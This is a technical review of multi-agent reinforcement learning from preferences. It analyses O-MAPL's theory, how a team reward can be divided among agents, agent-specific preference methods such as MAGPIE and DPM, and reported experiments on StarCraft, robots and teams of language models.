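Proposition 4.2 states that the likelihood is no longer concave, and the extreme-value loss no longer convex, if the mixing network has two or more layers. MIFQ's objective, by contrast, stays concave with any number of layers. The difference again comes from the rejected segments. In MIFQ, Q_tot appears only with a plus sign and V_tot only with a minus sign, so Q_tot can be concave and V_tot convex. In a comparison, Q_tot has a plus sign for one segment and a minus sign for the other, so it would have to be both concave and convex, which is only possible if it is linear.

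This is a good reason to prefer linear mixing for preferences, but a modest one, because much of the concavity disappears in practice. Bui and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that two-layer mixers overfit small offline datasets.

### What separate policies can copy

Each agent could compute its policy directly from its local values by multiplying μᵢ by exp((wᵢ^q qᵢ − wᵢ^v vᵢ)/β). But O-MAPL learns vᵢ separately, so the resulting numbers might not sum to 1 over the agent's actions, whereas weighted behaviour cloning always produces valid probabilities.

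Theorem 4.4 shows that, when the mixing weights are constant and the behaviour policy factorises, cloning gives the same formula as the other approach, times a correction term. Under these assumptions, the other agents' contributions multiply the weight of every action of agent i by the same factor, so they cancel when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves an ordinary softmax of wᵢ^q qᵢ, weighted by μᵢ. Bui and colleagues describe the correction as depending on the other agents' values and take it as support for the way the method assigns credit, but the cancellation removes that dependence. Other agents can still influence the policy in the actual algorithm, where the mixing weights and biases vary with the joint observation and action.

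Theorem 4.3 is the main guarantee for the local policies. It states that if each agent solves its own cloning problem, the product of the resulting policies also solves the team's cloning problem. The proof is short. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the team's objective

E[ e^z log( π₁(a₁|o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ|oₙ) ) ]

splits into one term per agent, and each agent can maximise its own term without affecting the rest. The mixing network only determines the weights e^z, so the theorem holds for any mixing network.

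However, the team's problem in this theorem allows only policies that factorise. Weighted cloning would otherwise reproduce the joint soft policy. Under this restriction, each agent can learn only how often the joint soft policy takes each of that agent's own actions, and not how those actions correlate with the other agents' actions.

The matching game shows how much harm this can do. Suppose β is 1, the behaviour policy chooses all four joint actions equally often, and training has found the correct Q-function. The game has only one step, so Q_tot equals the reward, and a matching pair gets e times the probability of a mismatched pair (the calculations for this game are not from the paper).

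| Joint action | Reward | Joint soft policy | Product of local policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 36.6% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 13.4% | 25% |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 13.4% | 25% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 36.6% | 25% |

Under the joint policy, the agents' actions match 73 per cent of the time. Each agent plays 0 half the time under that policy, so cloning teaches each to play 0 with probability one half, independently of the other, and their actions then match only 50 per cent of the time. The theorem is correct, since no other product of local policies has a higher cloning objective. But the team plays no better than chance, even though its reward and Q-function are right.

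At this temperature, coin-tossing is also the factorised policy with the most reward plus entropy, but that changes at lower temperatures. With β = 0.1, the agents' actions match more than 99.99 per cent of the time under the joint soft policy, and cloning it still produces two coin-tossers. Two agents that always play 0 would match every time, and their joint policy also factorises. So the best factorised copy of a good joint policy can be much worse than the best factorised policy.

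The outcome also depends on who generated the data. If both recorded agents already played 0 in 90 per cent of cases, independently of each other, cloning at β = 1 produces a team that matches 91 per cent of the time, close to the joint policy's 93 per cent. The problem can therefore go unnoticed in data from a team with a settled convention, then reappear when data from several teams are pooled. If half the recordings come from a team that always plays 0 and half from one that always plays 1, every recorded pair matches, but agents that clone the pooled data fail to match half the time. The agents could avoid this if their observations showed which convention applied, because each local policy could then learn to play 0 under one and 1 under the other.

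## Can the recovered team reward be divided among the agents?

O-MAPL learns one reward for the whole team. Knowing each agent's share of it would often be useful, for example to train a replacement for one robot or to find out which robot keeps lowering the team's performance.

People use "decomposition" for three different operations. Suppose one robot unlocks a storeroom and, four steps later, another carries out a parcel, for which the team earns 10. Splitting the value function means building the team's Q-function from local ones, as VDN and QMIX do. Unlocking the door then has a high value because it leads to the parcel. Splitting the reward means dividing the 10 at the step when it arrives, so the step when the door opens has no reward to divide. Assigning credit means measuring how much the outcome depended on each robot. If either robot had been absent, the parcel would have stayed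 inside, so each made a difference of 10, and the credits add up to 20.

### A share for each agent

When the mixing network is linear and its weights are fixed, the inverse soft Bellman operator suggests a way to split the reward. Putting O-MAPL's formulas for Q_tot and V_tot into the team's implicit reward gives

R(s,a) = Σ wᵢ^q qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) + b_q − γ E[ Σ wᵢ^v vᵢ(o′ᵢ) + b_v ].

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can collect the terms that belong to each agent:

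R(s,a) = Σ rᵢ(s,a) + b_q − γb_v, where rᵢ(s,a) = wᵢ^q qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) − γ wᵢ^v E[vᵢ(o′ᵢ)].

Suppose two agents have weights of 1, γ is 0.9, the local Q-values are 4 and 3, and the expected local values at the next step are 2 and 3. (The numerical examples in this section are not from the papers.) The agents' shares are 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 and 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. They add up to 2.5, which matches the reward computed from the team's values, 7 − 0.9 × 5. If the biases are not zero, the team reward also includes b_q − γb_v, which is not part of either agent's share.

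Agent i's share of the reward depends on the whole team, even though qᵢ uses only that agent's own observation and action. What an agent observes next often depends on what its teammates do, so the expectation of vᵢ depends on the joint action. A teammate's action can therefore change agent i's share even if agent i's own action stays the same.

The earlier version of MIFQ, by Bui and colleagues, returns a policy and an explicit local reward, Qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(o′ᵢ)], for each agent. Vᵢ is the log-sum-exp of that agent's own Q-values, so the reward comes from applying the inverse operator to each agent separately.

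These local rewards generally don't add up to the team reward, because a two-layer mixing network combines them. Its activation function, ELU, leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative input x into eˣ − 1. In the simplest such network, with one hidden unit, weights of 1 and no biases, local rewards of 1 and 0 produce a team reward of 0.63, and local rewards of 1 and 1 produce 0.86. The second agent's local reward of 1 adds only 0.23, but it would add 0.63 if the first agent's local reward were zero. If a weighted sum replaced the two-layer network, each agent's share of the team reward would be its local reward times its weight, but each agent could then learn without regard to the others.

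### Many splits of the same total

Suppose two warehouse robots can each work (a = 1) or idle (a = 0), and the team reward is 2a₁ + a₂. The natural split gives each robot the reward for its own work, but many other splits add up to the same total.

| Robot 1's share | Robot 2's share | Shares when both work |
|---|---|---|
| 2a₁ | a₂ | 2 and 1 |
| 2a₁ + 5 | a₂ − 5 | 7 and −4 |
| 2a₁ + a₂ | 0 | 3 and 0 |
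| a₂ | 2a₁ | 1 and 2 |

Demonstrations by the team and comparisons of its trajectories depend only on the total, so even unlimited data of these kinds can't distinguish one row from another. O-MAPL's regulariser doesn't help either, because it penalises the team reward and not the shares.

Requiring each share to depend only on the state and the robot's own action rules out the last two rows and removes most of the remaining freedom. Suppose f₁(s,a₁) + f₂(s,a₂) and g₁(s,a₁) + g₂(s,a₂) are two such splits of the same reward. Then f₁ − g₁ = g₂ − f₂. The left side does not depend on a₂ and the right side does not depend on a₁, so both sides can depend only on the state. The two splits therefore differ only by a transfer between the robots that does not depend on their actions. With n agents, n − 1 numbers remain free in each state, or 900 in total for ten agents and 100 states.

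This restriction determines that working instead of idling adds 2 to robot 1's reward and 1 to robot 2's, but it leaves open which robot has the larger share. In the second row of the table, for example, robot 1 gets 5 for idling while robot 2 gets −4 for working.

In a task of fixed length, a constant transfer of reward between the robots would not change what either learned from its own share, but a transfer that varies with the state could. Suppose the split moves 5 from robot 2 to robot 1 at every step when a shared cart is in robot 1's half of the warehouse, and moves 5 the other way when it is in robot 2's half. The team reward stays the same, but robots trained on their own shares would compete to keep the cart in their own halves.

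In O-MAPL, each local function receives only its own agent's observation, so a transfer can vary only with what both agents observe. Constant transfers are always possible and don't change the values of the training objectives, so the networks' random starting weights can influence the resulting split.

### When the value of an action depends on a teammate

Now suppose the two robots can also lift a heavy crate together, for an extra reward of 3. The team reward becomes

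r = 2a₁ + a₂ + 3a₁a₂.

Robot 1's work adds 2 to the team reward when robot 2 idles and 5 when robot 2 works. If each robot's share depended only on its own action, these two numbers would be equal, so no such split exists. When all four joint actions are equally common, the least-squares approximation is 3.5a₁ + 2.5a₂ − 0.75, which is off by 0.75 for every joint action. The matching game is the extreme case, because its whole reward comes from the combination of actions.

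A reward can be easy to split even when the Q-function is not. Suppose two robots must push a door together to reach a room where the rest of the task is worth 10. The immediate reward is zero for every joint action, so each robot's share can be zero. But with γ = 0.9, and if staying outside is worth nothing, Q is 9 when both robots push and 0 otherwise. No sum of functions that each depend on one robot's action can equal that. Conversely, the implicit reward can contain interactions even if Q_tot is a plain sum, because subtracting γE[V_tot(o′)] brings in the effect of the joint action on the next state.

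### What O-MAPL's local values leave open

O-MAPL's training pushes only the combined V_tot towards a soft value, and not each agent's own vᵢ. Proposition 4.5 in Bui and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the local value:

vᵢ(oᵢ) = (β/wᵢ^v) [ log Σ μᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) exp( wᵢ^q qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ)/β ) + log Cᵢ(oᵢ) ],

where the sum is over agent i's actions and Cᵢ is the correction term from the formula for the local policies. As in the local policies, the other agents' contributions cancel in Cᵢ, which leaves exp(wᵢ^v vᵢ/β) divided by the sum inside the first logarithm. Substituting this into the formula turns the right-hand side into vᵢ (a derivation not in the paper). The equation is therefore true for any vᵢ whatsoever. The proposition is right that vᵢ need not be the log-sum-exp of qᵢ, but it puts no limit on how far apart they can be.

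Suppose two agents each have two actions with local Q-values of 0 and 1, the behaviour policy chooses each action equally often, and β and the weights are 1. Each agent's soft value is then 0.62, and the team's is 1.24. Local values of 0.62 and 0.62 give the right team value, but so do 5.62 and −4.38. With γ = 0.9, switching from the first pair to the second lowers agent 1's share of the reward for any step that leads to this state by 4.5 and raises agent 2's by the same amount. The agents' policies stay the same because weighted cloning uses only the difference between Q_tot and V_tot, so good team behaviour is not evidence that the shares are right.

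The split becomes even more arbitrary in the implementation, where the mixing weights and biases for Q_tot depend on the joint observation and the joint action. Agent i's share is then

wᵢ(o,a) qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) − γ E[ wᵢ(o′) vᵢ(o′ᵢ) ],

so a teammate's action can change the weight on agent i's own Q-value. The network can also represent the same team reward in very different ways. In the crate example, which has only one step, let q₁ = 2a₁ and q₂ = a₂ in the first and last rows below, and let both be zero in the middle row. The table shows what each agent would receive when both work.

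| How the network represents the reward | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Left in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias contains the reward for the crate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The bias contains the whole reward | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Robot 1's weight rises from 1 to 2.5 when both work | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All three representations give the correct team reward for every joint action. Bui and colleagues checked the recovered reward by comparing its team totals on preferred and rejected trajectories, but this comparison can't distinguish between the three.

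### Rules that choose a split

If the data do not determine a split, the analyst has to choose one based on what the shares are for. The simplest rule divides the team reward r equally, giving each of n agents r/n. This rule needs only the team reward, but it gives an idle robot as much as a working one. The shares also depend on the reward's zero point, which comparisons of equally long clips do not determine. With two robots, adding 6 to every team reward would add 3 to each robot's share.

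Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something else:

Dᵢ(s,a) = r(s,a) − r(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a default action).

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it would add if the agents joined the team one at a time, taken over all possible orders, with agents who have not yet joined taking their default actions. In the crate example, with idling as the default, robot 1 adds 2 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.5 when both work. The pairs in the table are the shares of robots 1 and 2.

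| Who works | Team reward | Equal shares | Difference rewards | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Robot 2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 6 | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 3.5, 2.5 |

The difference rewards add up to 9 when both robots work, because each robot gets the full 3 for the crate, so they don't divide the team reward. They are still useful for training. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so in any one state the action with the highest difference reward also has the highest team reward. This guarantee can fail over several steps, because the subtracted term depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions affect. For example, a robot could increase its difference rewards by leaving a machine in such bad condition that only the robot's constant attention keeps it running.

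Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents whose contributions are always the same get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two tasks are the sums of the shares for each task. These conditions concern fairness but don't guarantee good incentives. Suppose the robots get in each other's way, so that the team earns only 0.5 when both work. Robot 1's Shapley value is then (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 if it works alongside robot 2, and zero if it idles. A robot trained on that share would work, even though this lowers the team reward from 1 to 0.5. Its difference reward for working would be −0.5, so training on that instead would correctly lead it to stop.

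Both rules depend heavily on the default action. If the default is to work, the difference rewards in the crate example are zero when both robots work, and robot 1 gets 1 − 6 = −5 for idling while robot 2 works. Idling is a sensible default for a warehouse robot, but it's much less clear what "doing nothing" would mean for a soldier holding a position or a driver in moving traffic.

They also need rewards for joint actions that the team may never have taken. For n agents, difference rewards require the reward for the actual joint action and for n altered ones. An exact Shapley value generally requires 2ⁿ rewards, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about a million for twenty. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders gives an approximation.

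An implicit reward makes these counterfactuals harder to compute. An explicit reward model can take an altered joint action directly as input. O-MAPL can compute Q_tot for the altered action, but recovering the reward also requires the expected V_tot of the next observation. The recording contains only the observation that followed the original action, so the analyst also needs a model of the environment. Comparing only the two Q_tot values avoids the need for that model, but the difference includes the effect on future rewards, so it measures credit for the outcome rather than a share of the step's reward.

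Uncertainty about the team reward also affects these rules. Demonstrations leave potential shaping, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), undetermined. The −Φ(s) term cancels when we subtract one joint action's reward from another's in the same state, but the expected value of Φ(s′) does not cancel if the actions lead to different next states. So two team rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can give an agent different amounts of credit.

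### Asking about each agent

Another way to get shares is to ask people how each agent did. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own teacher. The teacher for agent i compares two segments of the whole team's behaviour and chooses the one in which agent i did better, taking into account that agent's role and how well it worked with the others.

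MAGPIE trains an explicit reward model for each agent on its teacher's answers, using the Bradley–Terry model with discounted sums of rewards. Each reward model takes the global state and the joint action as input, because the same action may help or harm depending on what the other agents do. The team reward is the sum of the models' outputs, and QMIX learns a policy from it. Every 500 iterations, the algorithm collects 300 new comparisons per agent, updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards of stored steps. It also applies a small penalty when the models assign a lower team total to the segment a teacher prefers.

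Mu and colleagues contrast this with VDN, which starts from a known team reward and splits the value function. MAGPIE adds up the agents' shares to get the team reward, so the teachers decide the split before the total is computed.

The teachers' labels supply some of the missing information. If a transfer to robot 1 varied with the cart's position, robot 1's teacher would have to prefer segments with the cart in one place, which can be checked against the labels. The labels can't rule out constant transfers, because each teacher compares segments of equal length and a constant adds the same amount to both. According to the paper's Theorem 3, even unlimited labels determine each local reward only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

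The scale factors matter more than the constants because the method adds the local rewards. Theorem 4, which bounds the effect of errors in the reward models, uses the same scale factor for every agent, but the separate sets of labels don't ensure this. Suppose two segments differ by 1 in each robot's true reward. Robot 1's teacher picks the better segment 73 per cent of the time, and robot 2's more consistent teacher picks it 88 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model then infers a difference of 1 for the first robot but 2 for the second. A change that raises robot 1's true reward by 3 and lowers robot 2's by 2 raises the true team reward by 1, but it lowers the learned team reward by 1 because the model doubles robot 2's loss to 4.

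In their experiments, Mu and colleagues used hand-written scoring rules as teachers. The labels from these rules contain no mistakes, so they don't determine the scale, which depends on when and how training stops. The proof of Theorem 3 instead assumes that teachers make mistakes with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

The theory also assumes that when agent i changes its policy, its teacher prefers the result exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. Teachers who judged only the whole team could satisfy this and the theory's other conditions. Each local reward could then equal the team reward, making the sum n times as large. This sum would be fine for training a team, but dividing it by n would just give equal shares. The theory also guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the team's return by changing its policy alone. For example,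 if the only reward comes from a crate that two robots must lift together, both robots idling is a Nash equilibrium.

The clearest example of what the teachers count as an agent's contribution is Mu and colleagues' simulated mobile phone factory, where three agents control the speed of the stages that mount components, assemble phones and test them. The team reward penalizes each overflowing buffer once. Under the scoring rules, the component-mounting agent is responsible for overflows at its own stage and at assembly, and the assembly agent is responsible for overflows at assembly and at testing. An overflow at assembly therefore counts against two agents. This double counting is a reasonable way to make the first agent slow down when the next one can't keep up, but it comes from the people who wrote the rules, not from the team reward.

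In another of the paper's tasks, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and a listener has to go there. The speaker's rule checks whether its message names the right landmark, and the listener's rule rewards accurate movement to the landmark named. It seems fair that this blames the speaker for a wrong message, but a listener that follows a wrong message more accurately can end up further from the target, so its teacher may approve of a change that makes the team do worse. That would violate the assumption that links the labels to the team's return.

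In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, each agent's learned reward was highest near landmarks that the others had not occupied. This suggests that the models had learned a sensible measure of helping the team, though the scoring rules already contained it.

### Asking who contributed more

An earlier method, *Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (DPM), also uses comparisons between agents. According to Mu and colleagues, the labels indicate which of two agents contributed more within the same trajectory. Unlike team comparisons or agent-specific ones, these labels can determine constant transfers.

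Suppose the log-odds that the judge names robot 1 as the larger contributor equal robot 1's share minus robot 2's. When the team reward is 2a₁ + a₂ and both robots work, the natural split gives shares of 2 and 1, so the judge should name robot 1 in 73 per cent of cases. Moving 5 from robot 2's share to robot 1's raises that figure to over 99.99 per cent. If the team total is 3 and the gap estimated from the labels is 1, the shares must be 2 and 1. Clips of equal length determine the total only up to a constant, but that constant changes both shares equally, so the gap stays the same.

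The answers still depend on what the judge means by contributing. In the crate example, where the total is 6, a judge who measures contribution by difference rewards or Shapley values sees a gap of 1 between the robots. The judge's labels, combined with the total, then lead to shares of 3.5 and 2.5. A judge who thinks robots that lift a crate together deserve equal credit for the whole job sees no gap, which leads to shares of 3 and 3.

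The judge also has to know what each agent did. Bui and colleagues followed DPM and asked a language model to compare whole trajectories using summaries of how they ended. In their sample prompt, five marines fight six, and the summary lists each unit's remaining health, the number of deaths on each side and the length of the battle. In one battle two of the marines survive, but the summary does not show which marines did the damage or drew enemy fire. The summary may be enough to judge which battle went better for the team, but judging individual marines would require a record of the fight, because a marine that died protecting the others would otherwise look worse than one that hid.

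Mu and colleagues object that comparisons between agents assume similar roles, and are meaningless or misleading when the roles differ. The objection is strongest for pairs like the speaker and the listener. If the team earns 1 only when the speaker names the right landmark and the listener reaches it, neither can earn anything without the other. If each agent's default is to fail, each has a difference reward of 1 and a Shapley value of one half. A judge who ranks the listener higher may therefore be responding only to its movement.

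## What have experiments with multi-agent preference learning shown?

Experiments with teams mostly measure how well the trained agents perform and rarely check whether the learned reward is right. Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL, which learns a team's Q-function from comparisons, on 19 StarCraft II tasks and three simulated robots.

### O-MAPL's tasks and labels

Four of the StarCraft tasks come from SMACv1, where the teams in each task are fixed. In 2c_vs_64zg, for example, two large units fight 64 small ones. The other 15 come from SMACv2, where 5, 10 or 20 units from one of the game's three factions (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) fight an enemy team of equal or slightly larger size. The robots come from multi-agent MuJoCo, in which different agents control different joints of the same body.

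Bui and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of trajectories for each StarCraft task and 1,000 for each robot from recordings of weak, middling and strong teams. No human-labelled preference data existed for such tasks, so they generated the labels in two ways. One was a rule that prefers the trajectory from the better dataset. This rule ignores what happened in the trajectories, so it ranks a battle that a weak team won below one that a strong team lost.

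For StarCraft, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o produced a second set of labels by comparing summaries of finished battles. The labels for all 19 tasks cost about $42, or roughly a tenth of a cent per label. Researchers prompted GPT-4o to prefer battles in which the team kept its own units healthy while damaging the enemy, and to prefer the shorter of two similar battles, so it was mostly applying a criterion they had written. The robots' recorded states contain nothing as readable as a unit's health, so the robot tasks have only the rule's labels.

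Bui and colleagues compared O-MAPL with four other methods:

- Behavioural cloning copies the preferred trajectories.
- Separate IPL runs Inverse Preference Learning for each agent on its own.
- IPL with VDN adds up the agents' local values with equal weights, so it is O-MAPL without the mixing network.
- The two-stage method fits a reward model and then trains the team on it with OMIGA, an offline multi-agent algorithm.

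The table gives win rates in per cent for StarCraft and total rewards for the robots. The labels come from the rule unless stated otherwise. The averages over tasks are this report's own calculations from the published results.

| Task | O-MAPL | Two-stage | IPL with VDN | Separate IPL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 74.4 ± 24.7 | 63.5 ± 24.0 | 71.1 ± 22.0 | 60.4 ± 24.7 | 59.6 ± 25.0 |
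| corridor | 93.2 ± 13.5 | 49.0 ± 22.8 | 93.9 ± 11.6 | 89.8 ± 15.4 | 89.3 ± 15.5 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 30.7 ± 19.8 | 18.6 ± 18.8 | 22.3 ± 21.0 | 12.5 ± 16.5 | 12.7 ± 17.4 |
| Average of 19 StarCraft tasks | 35.1 | 24.4 | 32.5 | 22.8 | 25.8 |
| Same, with GPT-4o's labels | 38.5 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| Hopper | 1114 ± 154 | 890 ± 89 | 847 ± 65 | 782 ± 82 | 808 ± 39 |
| Ant | 1406 ± 164 | 1334 ± 151 | 1376 ± 142 | 1312 ± 156 | 1304 ± 122 |
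| HalfCheetah | 4382 ± 190 | 4234 ± 303 | 4288 ± 273 | 4029 ± 430 | 4120 ± 351 |

All five methods did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. Cloning, which uses the labels only to decide which trajectories to copy, improved about as much as O-MAPL did. This is probably because GPT-4o picked out better battles than the rule did, since it could see how each one ended.

### Where the gain comes from

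With rule-based labels, O-MAPL's average win rate on StarCraft was about 11 points higher than the two-stage method's. IPL with VDN was about 8 points higher than the two-stage method, so the mixing network added fewer than 3. That gain was consistent across both kinds of label, with O-MAPL beating IPL with VDN in 33 of 38 comparisons, tying in two and losing in three.

The other 8 points may not be due to the implicit reward alone, because the two-stage method also trains the team differently once it has a reward. It uses OMIGA, which has its own way of combining local values and turning them into policies. Part of the gap also comes from a single task, corridor, where the two-stage method won only 49 per cent of its battles and the other methods won about 90 per cent. Without that task, the gap shrinks to 6 points.

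Separate IPL also uses an implicit reward, but on average it did worse than cloning. Adding the agents' values into a single team value raised its average by nearly 10 points, the largest step between any two versions of IPL in the table. An implicit reward therefore helped on StarCraft only when the agents learned it together.

On Hopper, by contrast, the plain sum scored below the two-stage method, so the mixing network accounts for all of O-MAPL's lead over that method. On Ant and HalfCheetah, O-MAPL's lead over the plain sum is smaller than the spread of either method's scores. The scores on Hopper and Ant are also low. No method reached the average total reward of the recorded trajectories, which was 1,354 on Hopper and 1,515 on Ant.

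### What the spreads measure

Bui and colleagues describe the number after each ± as the standard deviation over four training runs with different random seeds, which can't be right for the win rates. On 6h_vs_8z, one of the hardest tasks, cloning scored 0.6 ± 3.8. Win rates can't be negative, and four non-negative numbers that average 0.6 have a standard deviation of at most 1.2.

The published figures also fit another reading, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. This reading assumes that each method played 128 batches of four games and that the spread is the standard deviation over batches. If three batches contained a single win each and the rest none, the average would be 0.6 and the spread 3.8, as published. Separate IPL's 0.2 ± 2.2 on the same task matches a single win in one batch. Chance alone gives a team that wins half its games a spread of 25 points over batches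 of four, so on this reading most of the spread in the table comes from having so few games in each batch.

On this reading, each win rate is based on 512 games and is more precise than it looks. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2.8 points from chance in the games, both on 2c_vs_64zg and in the 10-against-11 Protoss battles. O-MAPL's 3.3-point lead over the plain sum on 2c_vs_64zg could easily be luck, but its 8.4-point lead in the Protoss battles probably isn't. These standard errors don't include differences between training runs, which four runs are too few to measure well.

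### The recovered reward

Bui and colleagues also computed O-MAPL's implicit reward for the labelled trajectories. On 2c_vs_64zg with the rule's labels, it averaged 9.25 over a preferred trajectory and −8.36 over a rejected one. On every StarCraft task, the preferred trajectories had positive totals and the rejected ones had negative totals, so the learned reward separated the two groups.

They did not compare this reward with the true one, although both simulators provide it and Garg and colleagues had made that comparison for IQ-Learn. The win rates can't substitute for this comparison, because a reward that only recognised the style of a strong team would separate the rule's labels just as well, and a team trained on it might still win.

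The size of the totals is also hard to interpret. A gap of 17.6 between two trajectories means a Bradley–Terry judge would choose the worse one about once in 44 million comparisons. As with MAGPIE's scoring rules, error-free labels don't determine the size of the gap. Here it depends on the regulariser and on when training stopped. With GPT-4o's labels, the gap on the same task was 27.0. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger gaps may lead to more decisive policy updates, but a larger gap isn't evidence of a more accurate reward.

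The totals don't match the paper's objective either. Its regulariser pulls the reward of each step towards 1. A battle of five marines against six lasts around 25 steps, so both totals should be around 25 (a calculation not in the paper). The published totals are 4.80 and −4.49, so the code may scale or regularise the rewards differently from the paper.

### Other ways to use comparisons

Several other methods learn from preferences about teams, and they differ mainly in what the labels compare and whether they fit an explicit reward. DPM uses comparisons between agents as well as between teams. In *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024), Zhu and colleagues fit a reward model that accounts for dependencies over time and between agents. Kou and colleagues (2025) developed an agent-aware version of DPO. According to *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and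 colleagues, 2026), this method trains a predictor that turns preferences about the whole team into preferences about each agent, then uses those to train each agent's policy directly.

Mu and colleagues report that MAGPIE, which learns from a separate teacher for each agent, performed about as well as a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, both on benchmark tasks and in their simulated phone factory. The result is encouraging for agent-specific labels, but the teachers were scoring rules that made no errors, whereas human teachers would make some.

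The experiments do not show which of these methods works best. Bui and colleagues describe their two-stage baseline as an offline counterpart of DPM's approach, but it learns only from comparisons of whole teams, so it leaves out what is distinctive about DPM. Liu and colleagues tested two approaches of their own on a different kind of team and did not run O-MAPL or any of the other methods above.

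### Teams of language models

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, each with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, to work together on four kinds of task.

- **Writing:** one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a longer one.
- **Coding:** one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, which should use it.
- **Tool use:** the agents divide up the function calls needed to answer a request.
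- **Travel planning:** one agent arranges transport and hotels, and the other chooses meals and attractions.

In each training round, the agents' answers to 20 tasks are paired with answers from a comparator, which by default is a copy of the same agents. A fixed scoring rule labels the better answer in each pair. The agents then train on the four pairs whose winners scored highest, along with pairs from earlier rounds at a lower weight. Choosing those four pairs requires the scores, so the learner gets more information than the preferences alone would provide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true scores may not be available in practice and suggest choosing the pairs with a learned reward model or another proxy.

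As in O-MAPL's tests, people did not label any of the data. The writing rule checks the form of the summaries but not their accuracy. It checks whether the second summary is about two to three times as long as the first, whether it uses enough new words, whether the two share vocabulary, and whether they contain words such as "however".

One of the two approaches trains an explicit reward model on the pairs. The agents then write four new answers to each task, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores above the group's average. The other approach is multi-agent DPO, which fits the policies to the pairs directly. Its implicit reward for a joint answer is

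β Σᵢ log( πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) / μᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) ),

where the sum is over agents and oᵢ stands for everything agent i has seen so far.

This is a plain sum of one term per agent, so when the agents answer once without seeing each other's work, it cannot represent the matching game, just as VDN cannot. A reward model that takes the joint answer as input can represent it. The derivation of multi-agent DPO avoids this limitation by assuming that the agents can produce any distribution over joint answers, which separate agents cannot do.

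Liu and colleagues also tried a coordinator, a single larger model that receives all the information and writes both parts of the answer. The table gives the writing score and, for the other tasks, the percentage of answers that pass. "True reward" refers to separate agents trained on the scoring rule itself with the same group-sampling method.

| Method | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
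| Separate agents, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Separate agents, reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Separate agents, DPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Separate agents, true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Coordinator, reward model | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Coordinator, DPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |

The explicit reward model did better in five of the eight comparisons. Its clearest advantage was in travel planning with separate agents, where DPO left the agents performing worse than before training. Some of the other gaps mean little because the test sets are small. With 16 coding problems and five runs, the coordinator's difference of 1.4 points equals about one problem in one run.

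DPO's additive reward may explain part of this. In tool use, whether a call helps depends on whether the other agent has already made it. DPO trailed on this task with separate agents but led with a coordinator, which doesn't need to split the reward. Coding shows the same reversal on a smaller scale, but writing shows the opposite, so there must be other causes too.

These results seem to conflict with O-MAPL's, where learning without a reward model beat the two-stage method. One plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues' agents can write new answers during training and have the reward model score them, so each label helps to judge many answers that nobody compared. The two-stage method in the O-MAPL experiments could not benefit in this way because it had only a fixed set of recordings. Multi-agent DPO is also simpler than O-MAPL, with no separate value functions or mixing network.

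However, multi-agent DPO takes less time and memory to train. On the writing task with separate agents, it trained in 7 hours on one graphics processor, while the reward-model approach took 15 hours on the same hardware and used 50% more memory.

Using a team instead of a single model helped in coding but not in tool use. An untrained single model of about the same total size got 47.5 per cent of the tool-use requests right, more than twice as many as the separate agents did after training with a reward model. The team was faster, because each agent made one call per request while the single model made 2.4. In coding, the trained team scored 61.0 and the untrained single model 56.3.

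### What the results depend on

Collecting comparisons during training helped on most tasks. Liu and colleagues gave separate agents 80 labelled pairs, either all at the start or in four rounds of 20 during training. In tool use, collecting them in rounds raised the reward-model approach's score from 7.5 to 14.8 per cent and DPO's from 3.1 to 15.3. In coding, it raised DPO's score from 23.0 to 58.5. Travel planning with DPO was the exception, because the agents got worse midway through training and then supplied worse examples.

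When Liu and colleagues collected all the preference pairs for coding at the start, one agent ended up doing all the work while the other did nothing, however many pairs they added. They think this happened because the untrained models rarely cooperated, so the dataset contained few examples of cooperation to prefer. O-MAPL would probably have the same problem if it learned from recordings of teams that hardly work together.

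The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered even more. Liu and colleagues replaced group sampling with an actor-critic method, in which a central critic learns to predict the reward model's scores.

| Central critic trained on | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
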